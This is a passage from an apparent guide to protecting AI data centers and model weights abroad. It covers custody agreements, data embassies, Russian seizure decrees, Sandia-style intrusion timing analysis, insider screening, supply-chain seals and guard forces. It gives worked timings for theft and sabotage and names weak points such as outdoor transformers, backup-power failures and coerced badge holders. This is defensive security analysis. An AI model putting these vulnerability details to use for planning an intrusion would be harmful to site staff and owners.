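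Deciding who can order a shutdown is harder, because each party could misuse that power. The operator knows what the machines are doing, but its manager on site may be acting at gunpoint. The host can cut the electricity whatever the contract says, and sometimes it will have a good reason, such as a failing grid. The home state can revoke a license, which stops the next delivery but leaves the installed machines running unless they have a built-in technical lock.

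It seems sensible to require different approval for stopping the site than for releasing anything from it. One senior employee should be able to stop the machines alone, because finding a second person during a break-in could take too long. Copying weights off the site, or letting another party use the machines, should need consent from at least one person in a different country. Local staff then cannot hand over the model even under threat, and attackers have less reason to threaten them. A single disgruntled manager could still stop the site, but most owners would lose only hours or days of work, which is a smaller loss than the weights.

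The agreement must also specify what happens if the connection to headquarters fails. Otherwise, the operator can't get the second consent during an outage, which may be when it wants to move its weights to safety. Sending a copy abroad in advance avoids this problem.

### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to use treaties to get better custody of their servers abroad. A data embassy is a set of servers in another country that, with the host's consent, remain under the owning state's control and laws. Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data center since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM.

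Under this protection, called inviolability, the host promises that its police and other officials will stay out, much as it does for an ordinary embassy. The promise would be valuable to an operator worried about search warrants, tax raids or a quiet visit by the secret service, because a law-abiding government does these things through its own legal system and can agree not to do them.

Inviolability is only the host's promise to keep its own officials out, so it offers no protection against a burglar, a mob or a foreign missile. The host could also stop the servers without entering the protected rooms, because their electricity, cooling and network lines come from outside. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory notes that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Encryption reduces that danger more easily for stored copies than for running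 machines. If a government breaks its promise, the injured state can protest, retaliate or go to court, but by then the officials have already been inside.

Marks thinks the largest obstacle to data embassies is persuading a host to accept workloads it can't inspect. No Gulf state has a data embassy yet, and he expects simpler emergency arrangements to come first. An AI company would face another obstacle because embassies belong to states. Its home government would have to sign on its behalf, or the host would have to pass a special law.

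The idea suits a backup of the weights better than a gigawatt training site. A backup fits on a few encrypted disks, sits idle until needed, and uses little power, so it resembles Estonia's databases. A training site would take a large share of the host's electricity while remaining closed to the host's inspectors, and few governments would accept that without wanting some control in return.

### When the host state takes control by law

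Russia provides a recent example of how a government can gain control of private sites without sending soldiers. On August 24, 2026, Putin signed a decree that lets the state put a company's property under temporary management if the company has not protected important facilities well enough, including against drones. According to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026), an owner can lose control for acting too late, breaking security requirements, or taking too long to repair damage. The federal property agency becomes the manager by default, with all the owner's powers except the right to sell. The decree sets no time limit on this management.

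First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the decree was not nationalization or a change of ownership, according to Meduza's *Putin's decree allowing the state to take over companies* (2026). He is right that owners keep legal title, but an owner who cannot decide what the building does, who enters it or when the arrangement will end has lost custody for a guard's purposes.

The decree lists energy, communications, utilities, transport and logistics, and lets the authorities add any other facility they consider especially important. An AI data center could easily qualify. The repair clause would be particularly hard on a data center because a replacement transformer can take a long time to arrive. If a foreign attack wrecked the power supply, the host state could take over the site because the owner had not fixed it. An operator in such a country should keep dated records of its protective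 work and its orders for parts, since those records may be its only defense.

A second decree, on November 2, dealt with data centers directly, giving private owners ten days to set aside 10% of their floor space and capacity. They may keep using it until a government commission calls for it, and then have 24 hours to release it for a fee that the commission caps. CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026) gives these details. State-owned data centers are exempt. This is a mild form of requisition, since the owner keeps the building and gets paid.

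The Kyiv Independent describes the reserve as support for state systems. CNews reports that the text also covers information services belonging to Russian citizens and companies. If so, the commission could order one private operator to house another, perhaps a competitor, whose site had burned down.

The hypothetical 20-megawatt site from the threat statement would have to reserve 2 megawatts, or six or seven of its 64 racks. To release them within a day, staff must save the work in progress, then move or stop it, erase any weights on the machines, and let in the new user's technicians. The operator also needs customer contracts that allow it to withdraw capacity at a day's notice.

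The same decree makes it harder to move computing abroad. Russian services may temporarily use foreign computing capacity to cope with hostile acts by other states, but only if the commission agrees and the FSB, the domestic security service, approves. A company that booked a backup site in Kazakhstan could therefore need the FSB's permission to switch to it. Russian law already forbids storing citizens' personal data outside the country.

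A foreign operator's contract can't override a government decree, though the operator can ask for notice, compensation and arbitration in another country. The layout of the site is more useful, because if the racks that the state might claim are in their own room, with their own door and network, the operator can give them up without letting anyone near the rest.

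## Barriers, alarms and the time needed to respond

Once the operator has a plot and a custody agreement, it must decide how strong to make the doors, where to put the sensors and how close to keep the guards. These choices depend on one another, so it makes sense to settle them together. Nuclear sites have a method for this, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research center. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* explains it, and the IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) draws on Sandia's training course. The method treats a break-in as a race in which the response force has to reach the intruders before they finish a series of tasks.

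### Mapping the paths

Analysts start by dividing the site into nested areas, from the street to the target, and listing every way of getting from each area into the next. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, Rodriguez and Snell, 2007), the notes for a Sandia course, does this for a sample facility with a gate and a fence at the first boundary, three ways through the next, three into the building, and two each into the room and the enclosure around the target. That makes 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out and can leave by a different route, so there are 72 × 72, or 5,184, paths for a theft. Software can search them all, but it will miss paths if the analysts' list is incomplete. If a data hall shares a wall with the loading dock, for example, a thief could go through that wall and skip the corridor.

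Each step on a path gets a delay, in seconds, and a detection probability. Detection requires the sensor to pick up the intrusion, the signal to reach the person on watch, and that person to recognize it as a real intrusion. If each of these works nine times out of ten, the detection probability is 0.73.

The response time starts when the sensor reacts. It includes the time needed to check the alarm and call the guards, and the time the guards take to get ready, travel and assemble in sufficient numbers. The course recommends using a response time that the guards can reliably meet, which is longer than their average.

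The analyst then works backward from the target, adding up the delays, to find the last sensor whose alarm still leaves the intruders with more work than the guards need time. Sandia calls this the critical detection point. An alarm after it comes too late to stop the attack. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor up to and including that point detects the intruders:

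Interruption = 1 − (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × … × (1 − Dₖ)

D₁ to Dₖ are the detection probabilities of those sensors. Each bracket is the chance that one sensor misses, so their product is the chance that all of them miss. Getting there in time is not enough, so there is a second formula:

Effectiveness = interruption × neutralization

Neutralization is the chance that guards who arrive in time will stop the intruders by capturing them, killing them or driving them off. Analysts rate the whole site by its most vulnerable path because they assume attackers will find it.

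### A theft and a sabotage at the same site

The figures in this example are illustrative. Intruders climb a fence, cross a yard, and get through a building door, a corridor and the door of the data hall. Thieves then need 300 seconds at the rack to remove equipment, while a saboteur needs only 30 to do serious damage. The last two columns show how much work the intruders have left when they start each step.

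| Step | Detection | Delay | Time left, theft | Time left, sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.8 | 10 s | 670 s | 400 s |
| Yard | none | 40 s | 660 s | 390 s |
| Building door | 0.9 | 120 s | 620 s | 350 s |
| Corridor | none | 20 s | 500 s | 230 s |
| Hall door | 0.9 | 180 s | 480 s | 210 s |
| Work at the rack | none | 300 s or 30 s | 300 s | 30 s |

If the guards need 540 seconds to respond, an alarm at the fence or the building door gives them enough time to stop a theft, but an alarm at the hall door comes a minute too late. The fence alarm misses two intruders in ten and the building door alarm misses one in ten, so both miss with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability of interruption is 0.98.

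The saboteur finishes 400 seconds after reaching the fence, and the guards arrive 140 seconds after that. The probability of interruption is therefore 0, even though the three sensors together would miss only one saboteur in 500.

Suppose the site has no guards and relies on the police, who need 1,500 seconds to respond. That is roughly the response time at the invented site near the capital, where police normally take 20 minutes, if checking the alarm, making the call and leading the officers to the right door take another five. Thieves need only 670 seconds, so interruption is 0 for both attacks.

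The owner can add delay, which has to come after the alarm to count:

| Attack and response | Interruption now | Extra delay for 0.8 | Extra delay for 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, guards at 540 s | 0.98 | none | none |
| Sabotage, guards at 540 s | 0 | over 140 s | over 190 s |
| Theft, police at 1,500 s | 0 | over 830 s | over 880 s |
| Sabotage, police at 1,500 s | 0 | over 1,100 s | over 1,150 s |

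With guards on call, a locked cage around the racks that holds for 200 seconds is enough to raise the probability of interrupting sabotage from 0 to 0.98. Guards who could arrive in under 350 seconds would achieve the same without a cage. With police alone, the owner has to add 15 to 20 minutes of delay or hire guards. On a riot day, when the police take three hours to arrive, even the delay against theft is about 2 hours and 50 minutes too short.

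These results assume that the sensor reacts as soon as the intruder starts on the barrier, but some sensors react only when the door opens. If the building-door sensor worked that way, its alarm would leave 500 seconds to respond instead of 620, and the probability of interrupting a theft would drop from 0.98 to 0.8. It is therefore worth asking a supplier when a sensor reacts, as well as how often.

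### Ratings for doors and walls

Manufacturers' claims about strength are hard to compare, so buyers rely on standard tests. The European standard EN 1627 sorts doors, windows and shutters into six resistance classes. Testers attack a sample with the tools specified for its class, and it must hold for 3 minutes in class RC2, 5 in RC3, 10 in RC4, 15 in RC5 and 20 in RC6. Only time spent working on the sample counts, so a real attack may take longer.

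In the example, an RC4 hall door would delay an intruder for 600 seconds instead of 180. A saboteur would then have 630 seconds of work left when the hall-door alarm sounded, so an alarm from any of the three sensors would leave enough time to respond, and the probability of interruption would be 0.998. Upgrading that door would protect better against sabotage than any improvement to the sensors. If the site relied on police, it could fit RC4 doors in both places and interrupt thieves with probability 0.98, with only 20 seconds to spare, but it still couldn't stop the saboteur.

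A door's rating does not cover the wall beside it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft named after the top level of RAND's scale, want the walls, floor and ceiling around the most sensitive machines to form one continuous barrier. They rule out windows unless safety codes require them, and every opening for pipes, cables and air has to keep the barrier intact. This will take planning in a liquid-cooled hall, which needs large pipes, and the work is much cheaper to do before anyone pours the concrete.

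The draft also adopts response times from the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Guards have five minutes to answer an alarm if the material is in the open, and 15 if it is in approved locked containers. Racks running a model are more like the open case, since their memory holds the weights. A five-minute response would interrupt the saboteur in the example with probability 0.98, even with the original doors, but a 15-minute response would be too slow for either attack.

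### Distance, compartments, cameras and guards

Standoff distance, the space between the fence and the building, is an expensive way to delay an intruder. To hold up the saboteur for another 140 seconds, the yard would have to be about 420 meters wider, assuming he jogs at three meters a second. A better door costs far less than that much land. Standoff also keeps vehicle bombs away from the walls and gives the person watching the cameras open ground on which to see who set off the alarm.

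Compartments are usually a better investment. If each group of racks has its own locked room, an intruder reaches the extra door only after passing every sensor on the path, so the door gives guards more time whichever sensor raises the alarm. A saboteur who gets into one room can also damage only that group before the guards arrive. The general rule is to detect intruders as far out as possible and delay them as close to the target as possible.

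The timing is worse for transformers that stand in the same yard. A saboteur needs 10 seconds to get past the fence, 40 to cross the yard and perhaps 30 to do the damage, or about 80 in total. The guards are nine minutes away.

Cameras save time as well as providing evidence. The guards in the example have a margin of 80 seconds at the building door and 130 seconds at the fence. If someone has to walk out and look before calling them, and this adds three minutes, the probability of interrupting a theft falls from 0.98 to 0. A camera pointed at each sensor lets the person on watch check an alarm in seconds if there is enough light, so the lighting has to suit the cameras and have backup power.

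Placing guards inside the building shortens the response most directly. Two guards a minute from the hall door would be in time for any alarm in the example. But interruption, as Sandia defines it, requires enough people to make the intruders stop and deal with them. Suppose the guards have a 0.9 chance of defeating the four thieves in the threat statement and a 0.1 chance of defeating the armed group of twelve. With a 0.98 chance of interruption, effectiveness would be 0.88 against the thieves and about 0.1 against the armed group. Spending more on sensors would barely raise the second figure. Sites usually run exercises to find out how good their guards are.

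Testing each improvement separately can show which ones a site needs. In one of Matter, Rodriguez and Snell's examples, a saboteur is heading for a pump and the guards need 120 seconds to respond. The probability of interrupting the saboteur in time is 0.64. Faster guards, a better sensor on the outer door and a pump that takes longer to damage together raise it to 0.9973. They note that the site probably doesn't need all three, and by the same formula the door sensor alone would raise the probability to 0.91. In another of their examples, the probability of interruption is 0.6 as long as the guards need no more than six minutes, but it falls to zero at seven. Adding a fence sensor with a detection probability of 0.9 raises the probability of interruption at seven minutes to 0.9, because the alarm sounds earlier.

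### What unrest does to the numbers

A site that passes a security assessment on a normal day can fail it during a riot, even if its barriers are unchanged, because unrest changes the conditions the assessment assumed.

A crowd at the fence weakens detection first. People lean on the fence, throw things at it and set off its sensors, and whoever is on watch has to check every alarm. At 30 seconds each, two alarms a minute take up all of that person's time. The alarm from a real intrusion can then wait in the queue, or the person may start to dismiss alarms from that side. A drop in the probability of detection at the fence from 0.8 to 0.3 matters little as long as the guards still arrive in 540 seconds. The building door is beyond the crowd, so its alarm still comes in time, and the probability of interrupting a theft is 0.93.

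Blocked roads lengthen the response time. If the guards need 640 seconds instead of 540, the building-door alarm comes too late and only the fence alarm can bring them in time. On a quiet day, this would reduce the probability of interruption to 0.8. With a crowd at the fence, it would be 0.3. Neither the delay nor the crowd is serious alone, but a riot is likely to cause both.

A power cut can stop cameras, lights, sensors and radios at once, and some electric locks release when they lose power so that people can escape. The formula multiplies the chances of a miss as if each sensor failed independently, so it badly overstates protection when one failure can disable them all. If the backup power for the alarms fails on one night in 20, the average probability of interruption falls only from 0.98 to 0.93, but it is 0 on the night of the failure. Attackers may be able to tell which night that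 is. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) includes sample plans for testing backup power, fence delay and response time. An operator in an unstable city could run such tests with the grid supply switched off and a detour on the guards' route.

The owner should therefore calculate the result separately for a normal day, a day with a march and a day without grid power. If the worst result is unacceptable, the owner can prepare for that day by moving guards inside beforehand, doubling the watch on the cameras or closing off part of the hall.

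### How far to trust the result

A figure such as 0.98 looks more exact than it is, because the delays behind it usually come from a few tests on particular barriers. In the Sandia report *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) note that budgets often limit a test to six attempts or fewer, and many tests have only one to three. Testers also learn between attempts, while a real intruder usually gets one try, so later attempts can make a barrier look weaker than it is. At the time of the report, much of the underlying data was already more than 30 years old.

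Analysts have traditionally responded by choosing cautious figures, with short delays, long response times and low probabilities of detection. They often halve the average delay to represent a highly skilled attacker. In the example, this would leave thieves with 335 seconds of work and reduce the probability of interruption from 0.98 to 0. Rivera and colleagues object that the caution accumulates. An intruder with ten tasks is unlikely to do all of them unusually fast, so the cautious figures make long paths look weaker than they are, and owners spend money defending against attacks that would probably fail. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks.

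They propose replacing the single figures with probability distributions. An analyst starts with an expert's estimate of how long a barrier might last and updates it with any available test results. The output is a range of likely delays for the whole path. An older Sandia method, EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), already allowed for some of this uncertainty and could run on a programmable pocket calculator (Bennett 1977, *EASI*). For each sensor, EASI multiplies four probabilities: that every earlier sensor missed the intruders, that this one detects them, that the message reaches the guards, and that the remaining delay exceeds the response time. The sum over all sensors is the probability of interruption.

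EASI can be applied to the example by treating every time, including the guards' 540 seconds, as an average with a standard deviation of 30%, and assuming that messages always get through. The probability of interrupting theft is then about 0.72 instead of 0.98. For sabotage it is about 0.2 instead of 0, because sometimes the guards are quick and the saboteur is slow. Most of the drop for theft comes from treating 540 seconds as the guards' average, which is a good reason to follow the course's advice and plan with a time they nearly always meet.

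Neutralization is even harder to estimate. In slides that accompany the course notes, the presenter says the class will use a "now-discredited" shortcut, which multiplies the probability of interruption along a path by a crude estimate of neutralization based on numbers, weapons and arrival times. Current practice is to write a detailed attack scenario and test it with simulations or exercises. Effectiveness is still the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralization, but both must be estimated for the same attack.

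Attackers also adapt, so a site that improves one door may send them to another. Rivera and colleagues describe the attacker's best plan as avoiding detection up to the critical detection point and then moving as fast as possible, since alarms after that point come too late to matter. Analysts usually respond by checking every path, repeating the calculation for intruders who use force, stealth or deception, and having experts invent attacks that the diagram leaves out. This work has to continue after construction, because a new door or a different guard post can change which path is weakest. The IAEA's evaluation guide does not explicitly address aircraft or attacks from a distance, although it says its general methods may be useful there.

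I would trust the method most for comparing options. Rivera and colleagues think it ranks paths of similar length reasonably well, but they advise considerable skepticism about the probabilities themselves. Learning that a cage does more than a second fence is useful to an owner even if neither figure is exact, whereas reporting only a probability of 0.98 to the board is not.

Of everything that can invalidate the inputs, insiders do the most damage. In the threat statement, the four thieves have a stolen badge. Suppose it opens each of the two doors in ten seconds without setting off an alarm. The thieves then need 390 seconds, and only the fence sensor can still detect them. Even if it does, the guards arrive 150 seconds too late, so the probability of interruption falls from 0.98 to 0. A stronger door wouldn't help, because the badge would open that one too.

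## Controlling who reaches the racks

In the last example, a stolen badge defeated two strong doors. An owner therefore has to control who holds a badge, what it opens, and what people bring in or carry out. The equipment needs as much attention as the people, because a server altered before it arrives can do as much harm as one a technician alters later.

### From job application to rack door

Screening starts before the job offer. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work up to custody of the model weights. Applicants fill in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for American security clearances, and the company checks the answers against any private sources it can legally use. For the two highest levels, it also interviews the applicant and their references. The company repeats the screening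 every 18 months at the lowest level, every 13 months at the highest, and whenever someone moves to a more sensitive job.

A company can't grant a security clearance, because a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, according to a RAND report on vetting. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private screening is good enough to keep out agents of a capable state. Such screening is less reliable in a hostile country, where the government that keeps the police records may have sent the applicant. Screening also reveals more about a person's past than about what they will do if someone threatens them later.

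An employee's badge should open only the areas their job requires. An electrician needs access to the transformer yard but not the data hall. The draft calls any area that may hold protected information a Red Zone, including an office in another city if it has a terminal on the protected network. Every Red Zone entrance has a mantrap with sensors that detect a second person slipping in, and a lock that requires more than one proof of identity, such as a card and a fingerprint. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside.

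Inside, the draft applies the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with the protected equipment. Both people must hold the highest level. Everyone else, including the manufacturer's technicians, must be escorted at all times by someone at that level, and their actions must be logged.

The rule is expensive because keeping two people in a hall around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Leaving the hall locked and empty between visits is cheaper. The software already works around failed machines, so many repairs can wait for one of two four-hour visits a day, which would take about three employees. Two people still have to be on call for urgent problems such as a coolant leak.

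When people leave, the operator has to cancel their badge, PIN, fingerprint and accounts at the same time, and change any codes they shared with others. Accounts matter because each server has a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to restart the machine or change its firmware remotely, according to Guo and Tomlinson. A former administrator who still has access to the controller can do this without a badge. Contractors' employees are easy to miss, since their employer may not tell the site that they have left.

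### The night worker in Chicago

C I Host, which rented out space for other firms' servers, advertised cameras, card readers, biometric locks and mantraps at its Chicago site. Thieves still broke into or robbed the site at least four times between August 2005 and October 2007, according to police reports and former customers cited in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* (Goodin, 2007).

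In September 2005, intruders cut a hole through a wall. Chief executive Christopher Faulkner later said that a break-in that year may have taken seven hours, and that the company added overnight staff afterwards. A year later, an intruder held a gun to an employee's head, then blindfolded and bound them.

In October 2007, two masked men waited in the hallway for a data center's only night-shift worker to come out. They swiped his badge, entered his PIN and forced him to put his finger on the scanner, according to *Data center robbery leads to new thinking on security* (Thibodeau, 2008). They held him for two hours. The security firm's guard was not at his post.

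Faulkner said the robbers got in by an old fire escape, but the company told customers in a letter that they cut through reinforced walls with a power saw. Police counted at least 20 stolen servers. Faulkner put their price when new at $50,000 to $100,000, while *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007) gives $15,000. The company's lawyer thought the thieves probably knew the building and its operations, which suggests inside help but doesn't prove it.

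If Faulkner's account of the door is right, the lock required three proofs of identity, and one frightened man supplied them all. Requiring several proofs protects against someone who has stolen a card, but an attacker who has captured the cardholder can make him provide every one. A second approval from a person in another building would have been harder to force.

A regular check-in would also have helped. If the night worker had been required to press a button every 30 minutes, a missed press would have raised the alarm with about an hour and a half of the robbery left. Police who took 20 minutes to respond would have arrived while the robbery was still going on.

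### From truck to rack and out again

Thieves stole chips at gunpoint long before AI made them so expensive. In 1993, six gunmen walked into a computer repair shop in Irvine, California, while two employees were preparing a last-minute shipment (Los Angeles Times, *6 Gunmen Steal Computer Chips at Irvine Firm*, 1993). They stole chips and ignored the other equipment. It was the county's third such robbery in ten months.

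Custody of a server should begin at the factory. The supplier closes each crate with a numbered seal and sends the numbers to the site separately, so that a thief who replaces a seal can't also change the list. At the loading dock, two employees check the seals against the list, photograph the crate and scan the serial numbers while the driver stays outside the building.

An intact seal doesn't prove that the contents are sound, because someone may have altered them before packing. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems as well as computers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays and electrical tests on critical parts before first use, and tests on a sample of accelerators to check that they reject unsigned firmware. The American guidance they build on lists reasons to inspect again, such as new packaging or a different seller.

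Each tray then goes into a rack under a fresh seal, and the inventory records its serial number, position and seal number. The SL5 draft also calls for accelerators with an identity key built in at the factory. Such a chip can prove to a remote computer which chip it is and what firmware it runs, a process called attestation. A site could use attestation to take inventory of its running chips without opening a rack. Spares in the storeroom can't attest without power, so someone has to count them by hand.

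Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count a site's chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They are writing about treaties between states, but the method would also suit an operator and a landlord who don't trust each other's figures. They caution that anyone who extracts a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

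Before a faulty tray leaves for repair, two employees should remove its flash drives, which may still hold data. When the tray returns, the site should treat it as a new delivery because, as Guo and Tomlinson note, malicious firmware can survive both an operating system reinstall and a disk replacement. When a drive is retired, the site should destroy it on the premises in front of a witness and record its serial number.

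Disks may also travel for ordinary reasons. The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and transfers too large for that limit have to go by encrypted disk. This closes a route for hackers, but it means couriers carry disks routinely, and each disk needs the same seals and records as a server.

### Three documents on physical access

The SL5 draft is the most detailed of three 2026 documents that bear on access. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft covers only the computing environment, so an operator could follow all of it and still have no rule about who may enter the hall. The NIST draft does name insiders as a critical risk, and counts AI agents among them because they act on their own inside the system.

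RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running trained models, with few people allowed physical access and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A few months earlier, Comer and Young's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) described similar design choices. It started with the steps of the site's work and a generic architecture, then aggressively cut unnecessary steps and features. The resulting design has minimal staff on site, restricted deliveries and a service that runs intermittently.

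| Document | Protects against | Rule on entry | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Spies, bribed staff and intruders working for the most capable states | Two people at the highest level; escorts for everyone else | A large pool of vetted staff; repairs wait for escorts |
| NIST draft | Hackers, insiders and tampered parts | None | Constant monitoring; human approval of critical actions |
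| RAND design | Theft or alteration of finished models by the most advanced states | Restricted physical access | Fixed software; limited connections |

The SL5 draft's rules need many trustworthy people who can get to work, which is a practical weakness in an unstable city. If roadblocks stop half of a team of ten, the other five would each have to work 67 hours a week to keep two people in the hall around the clock. A tired manager may then let someone go in alone.

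RAND's approach suits such a place better because it needs fewer employees, which leaves fewer people to threaten. But RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since its restrictions make it impractical for most users. It also covers only models that are already trained. The SL5 draft is the better starting point for training, because a developer that changes its training code every day couldn't work with fixed software.

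### Threats, bribes and divided loyalty

Faulkner now trains his staff to "fully cooperate" with intruders. That is the right rule for hardware, since no tray is worth a life. Staff who cooperate still can't hand over the weights if releasing them requires consent from another country. Banks do something similar with time-locked safes, and post notices that staff can't open them. A data center should advertise its arrangement too, because it protects employees only if their attackers know about it.

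Threats to an employee's family are harder to deal with, since the employee may go to work as usual and say nothing. If people lose their badge and their wages for reporting a threat, they will keep quiet. The operator can promise in advance to keep paying anyone who reports one, and to move the family somewhere safe.

Bribery is a risk partly because one compute tray costs as much as a technician on $30,000 a year earns in ten years. The two-person rule forces a thief to bribe two people, but if the same two always work together, they soon become a single target. NIST's guidance suggests rotating such duties. Ten employees can form 45 different pairs, so if a supervisor picks a pair at random for each of two visits a day, two bribed employees will work together about once every three weeks. Random pairing won't stop a patient pair, but it keeps them from telling an accomplice in advance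 which night to come.

A site that keeps local hires out of the hall could end up with nobody qualified to go in, because foreign staff are usually the first to leave when a crisis begins. It's better to give nobody sole control of anything important, whatever their nationality. Managers should also look out for open conflicts with colleagues, which often precede insider crimes, according to the same NIST guidance. In an unstable city, I would also watch for sudden debts and repeated requests to swap shifts. None of these signs proves anything, and monitoring can turn into prejudice if managers watch only the local staff.

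### Letting in firefighters and soldiers

A fire crew can't wait for two vetted escorts, so the site needs a written emergency exception to its normal rules. NIST's guidance on requiring two approvals recognizes the danger of delay when public safety is at stake. The site also has to guard against impostors. In 2007, a gang posing as police talked its way past uniformed guards at a Verizon data center in London and then tied them up, according to Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007).

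A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Check the emergency on the site's own sensors and cameras. Call the visitors' control room on a number already on file, not one they provide. If the sensors show a fire, open the gate first and call while the engines drive in.
2. Have the senior person on shift cut the power to the affected room, which makes the firefighters safer and clears any weights from the accelerators' memory.
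3. Unlock only the route to that room. People in other rooms must still be able to get out.
4. Send an employee with each team as far as is safe. Beyond that point, someone follows the team on camera and writes down who enters and what they carry.
5. Count everyone out, take their names and units, and lock the room. Nobody switches a machine back on until the inventory is finished.

Soldiers may refuse an escort, and guards shouldn't fight them over it. Staff can still record when the soldiers arrived and which doors they used, preferably in a log that is copied to another country.

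Two employees who were not on duty should do the inventory. Scanning the serial number and checking the seal on each of the 1,152 compute trays at the hypothetical 20-megawatt site would take them nearly five hours, at 15 seconds per tray. They should also look for anything new, such as an extra cable or an unfamiliar box. An attacker can walk into a shared data center and plant a spying device, according to an article in Lawfare. A visitor during a fire could do the same.

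The site can then bring the machines back in stages, after checking their firmware. Attestation helps with this check, but makers of current accelerators don't claim that their protections withstand physical attack. If strangers spent a night alone with the racks, passing attestation is not enough, and the site should open and examine a sample of trays before loading model weights onto any machine.

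### Signs that access control has failed

A gap in the door log may be harmless if a power cut stopped every reader at once, but a gap at one door while the others kept recording needs an explanation the same day. Local administrators shouldn't be able to edit the only copy of the log. John Watters, a security consultant quoted by Thibodeau, suggests comparing door records with computer records, since someone who badges into the hall and never logs in may be there for another reason. A console login while the user's badge is outside the building is just as suspicious.

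Technicians in a hurry will sometimes replace a seal and forget to record it. The site should still treat that tray as if an intruder had opened it until someone has inspected it. If unrecorded seals become common, staff won't notice one that an intruder has replaced.

Counting trays is the best check on theft, because every tray the site has received should be installed, in the storeroom, away for repair or destroyed. Suppose the site has received 1,200 trays. If 1,152 are in racks, 30 are in the storeroom, 12 are at the repairer and 5 have been destroyed, the total is 1,199, so one tray, worth about $300,000, is missing.

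On a monitoring screen, a stolen tray looks the same as a broken one. After the 2007 robbery, C I Host's support staff told several customers that a router had failed, according to Goodin. At a site where hardware breaks every day, a theft could go unnoticed for weeks among the repair reports. Someone other than the person who holds the storeroom key should therefore match each fault report to a physical tray.

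## Raising, directing and testing guards

Two figures represent a guard force in the calculations: how long it takes to arrive and how likely it is to stop the intruders. Both depend on who employs the guards, how many are on duty, what the law lets them do and how honestly they have been tested. Whose orders they follow also matters, especially if the owner and the host state come into conflict.

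### Five kinds of guard

| | Legal power | Reliability | Cost to the owner | Takes orders from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company guards | Usually a private citizen's, plus the owner's right to refuse entry | Know the site well; few in number | Wages, training, idle hours | The owner |
| Contract guards | The same; a license may add firearms | Varies with the contractor's pay and training | A fee that can rise or fall quickly | The contractor, which answers to the owner |
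| Police | Arrest, search, and force under police law | Good on quiet days, scarce in a riot | Little, unless the site wants its own detachment | Police chiefs and the interior ministry |
| Host-state soldiers | Whatever host law gives them | Strongest against armed groups; may leave for a more urgent task | Often housing, fuel or a payment to the state | The host government |
| Home-state forces | None without the host's consent | Loyal to the owner's country but seldom available | Little | The home government |

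Private guards have narrow powers even when they work for a government. About 13,000 contract guards screen visitors to American federal buildings for the Federal Protective Service (FPS). They may detain a visitor who refuses to take a prohibited item away, and they may seize illegal items, but only FPS's own staff can make an arrest. These details come from *Federal Protective Service* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

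The same report shows the main weakness of contracting: the contractor may not send enough guards. Since 2022, the Social Security Administration has closed offices 510 times for lack of guards, and the tax service has closed 30 of its centers for a full day. A data center can't solve the problem by closing, so its contract should include a penalty for empty posts and let the owner remove a guard or run surprise tests. It makes sense to put the owner's employees in the control room and at the hall door, where a disloyal guard could do the most damage, and contractors at the fence and the gates.

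The owner can't give orders to police or soldiers, even if it pays for their fuel. Their commanders may send them to guard a ministry or a bridge on the day the site needs them. An American company abroad also has no promise of help from US forces. According to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites in other countries.

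Private guards are also subject to the host country's law. If the government sends troops to take over the site, a local guard who resists risks prison, and his family has to go on living in that country. The owner should tell guards in writing that they don't have to resist officials and need only call headquarters.

### Who protects American data centers

In the United States, owners guard their own data centers, local police respond to alarms, and no federal agency is in charge of protecting the centers. The government divides critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would badly harm security, the economy or public health, into 16 sectors, each with a responsible agency. Data centers don't have their own sector. At a House hearing in spring 2026, Representative Andy Ogles complained that nobody could tell which agency should understand the risk or lead the response to an attack,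 according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, comes closest to filling the role, but it only gives advice and has no guards to send. In its new strategy, it promises to equip advisers in its ten regional offices to help with both physical and cyber security, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people who work in AI data centers. Cloud companies that host federal systems must, however, meet physical security rules. The law that sets standards for the government's own data centers was due to expire in September 2026, and Congress was not working on a replacement, according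 to Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September*.

Several proposals in 2026 would change this:

- The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the seventeenth sector, with CISA in charge and federal minimum standards for physical security. It would include only the largest sites.
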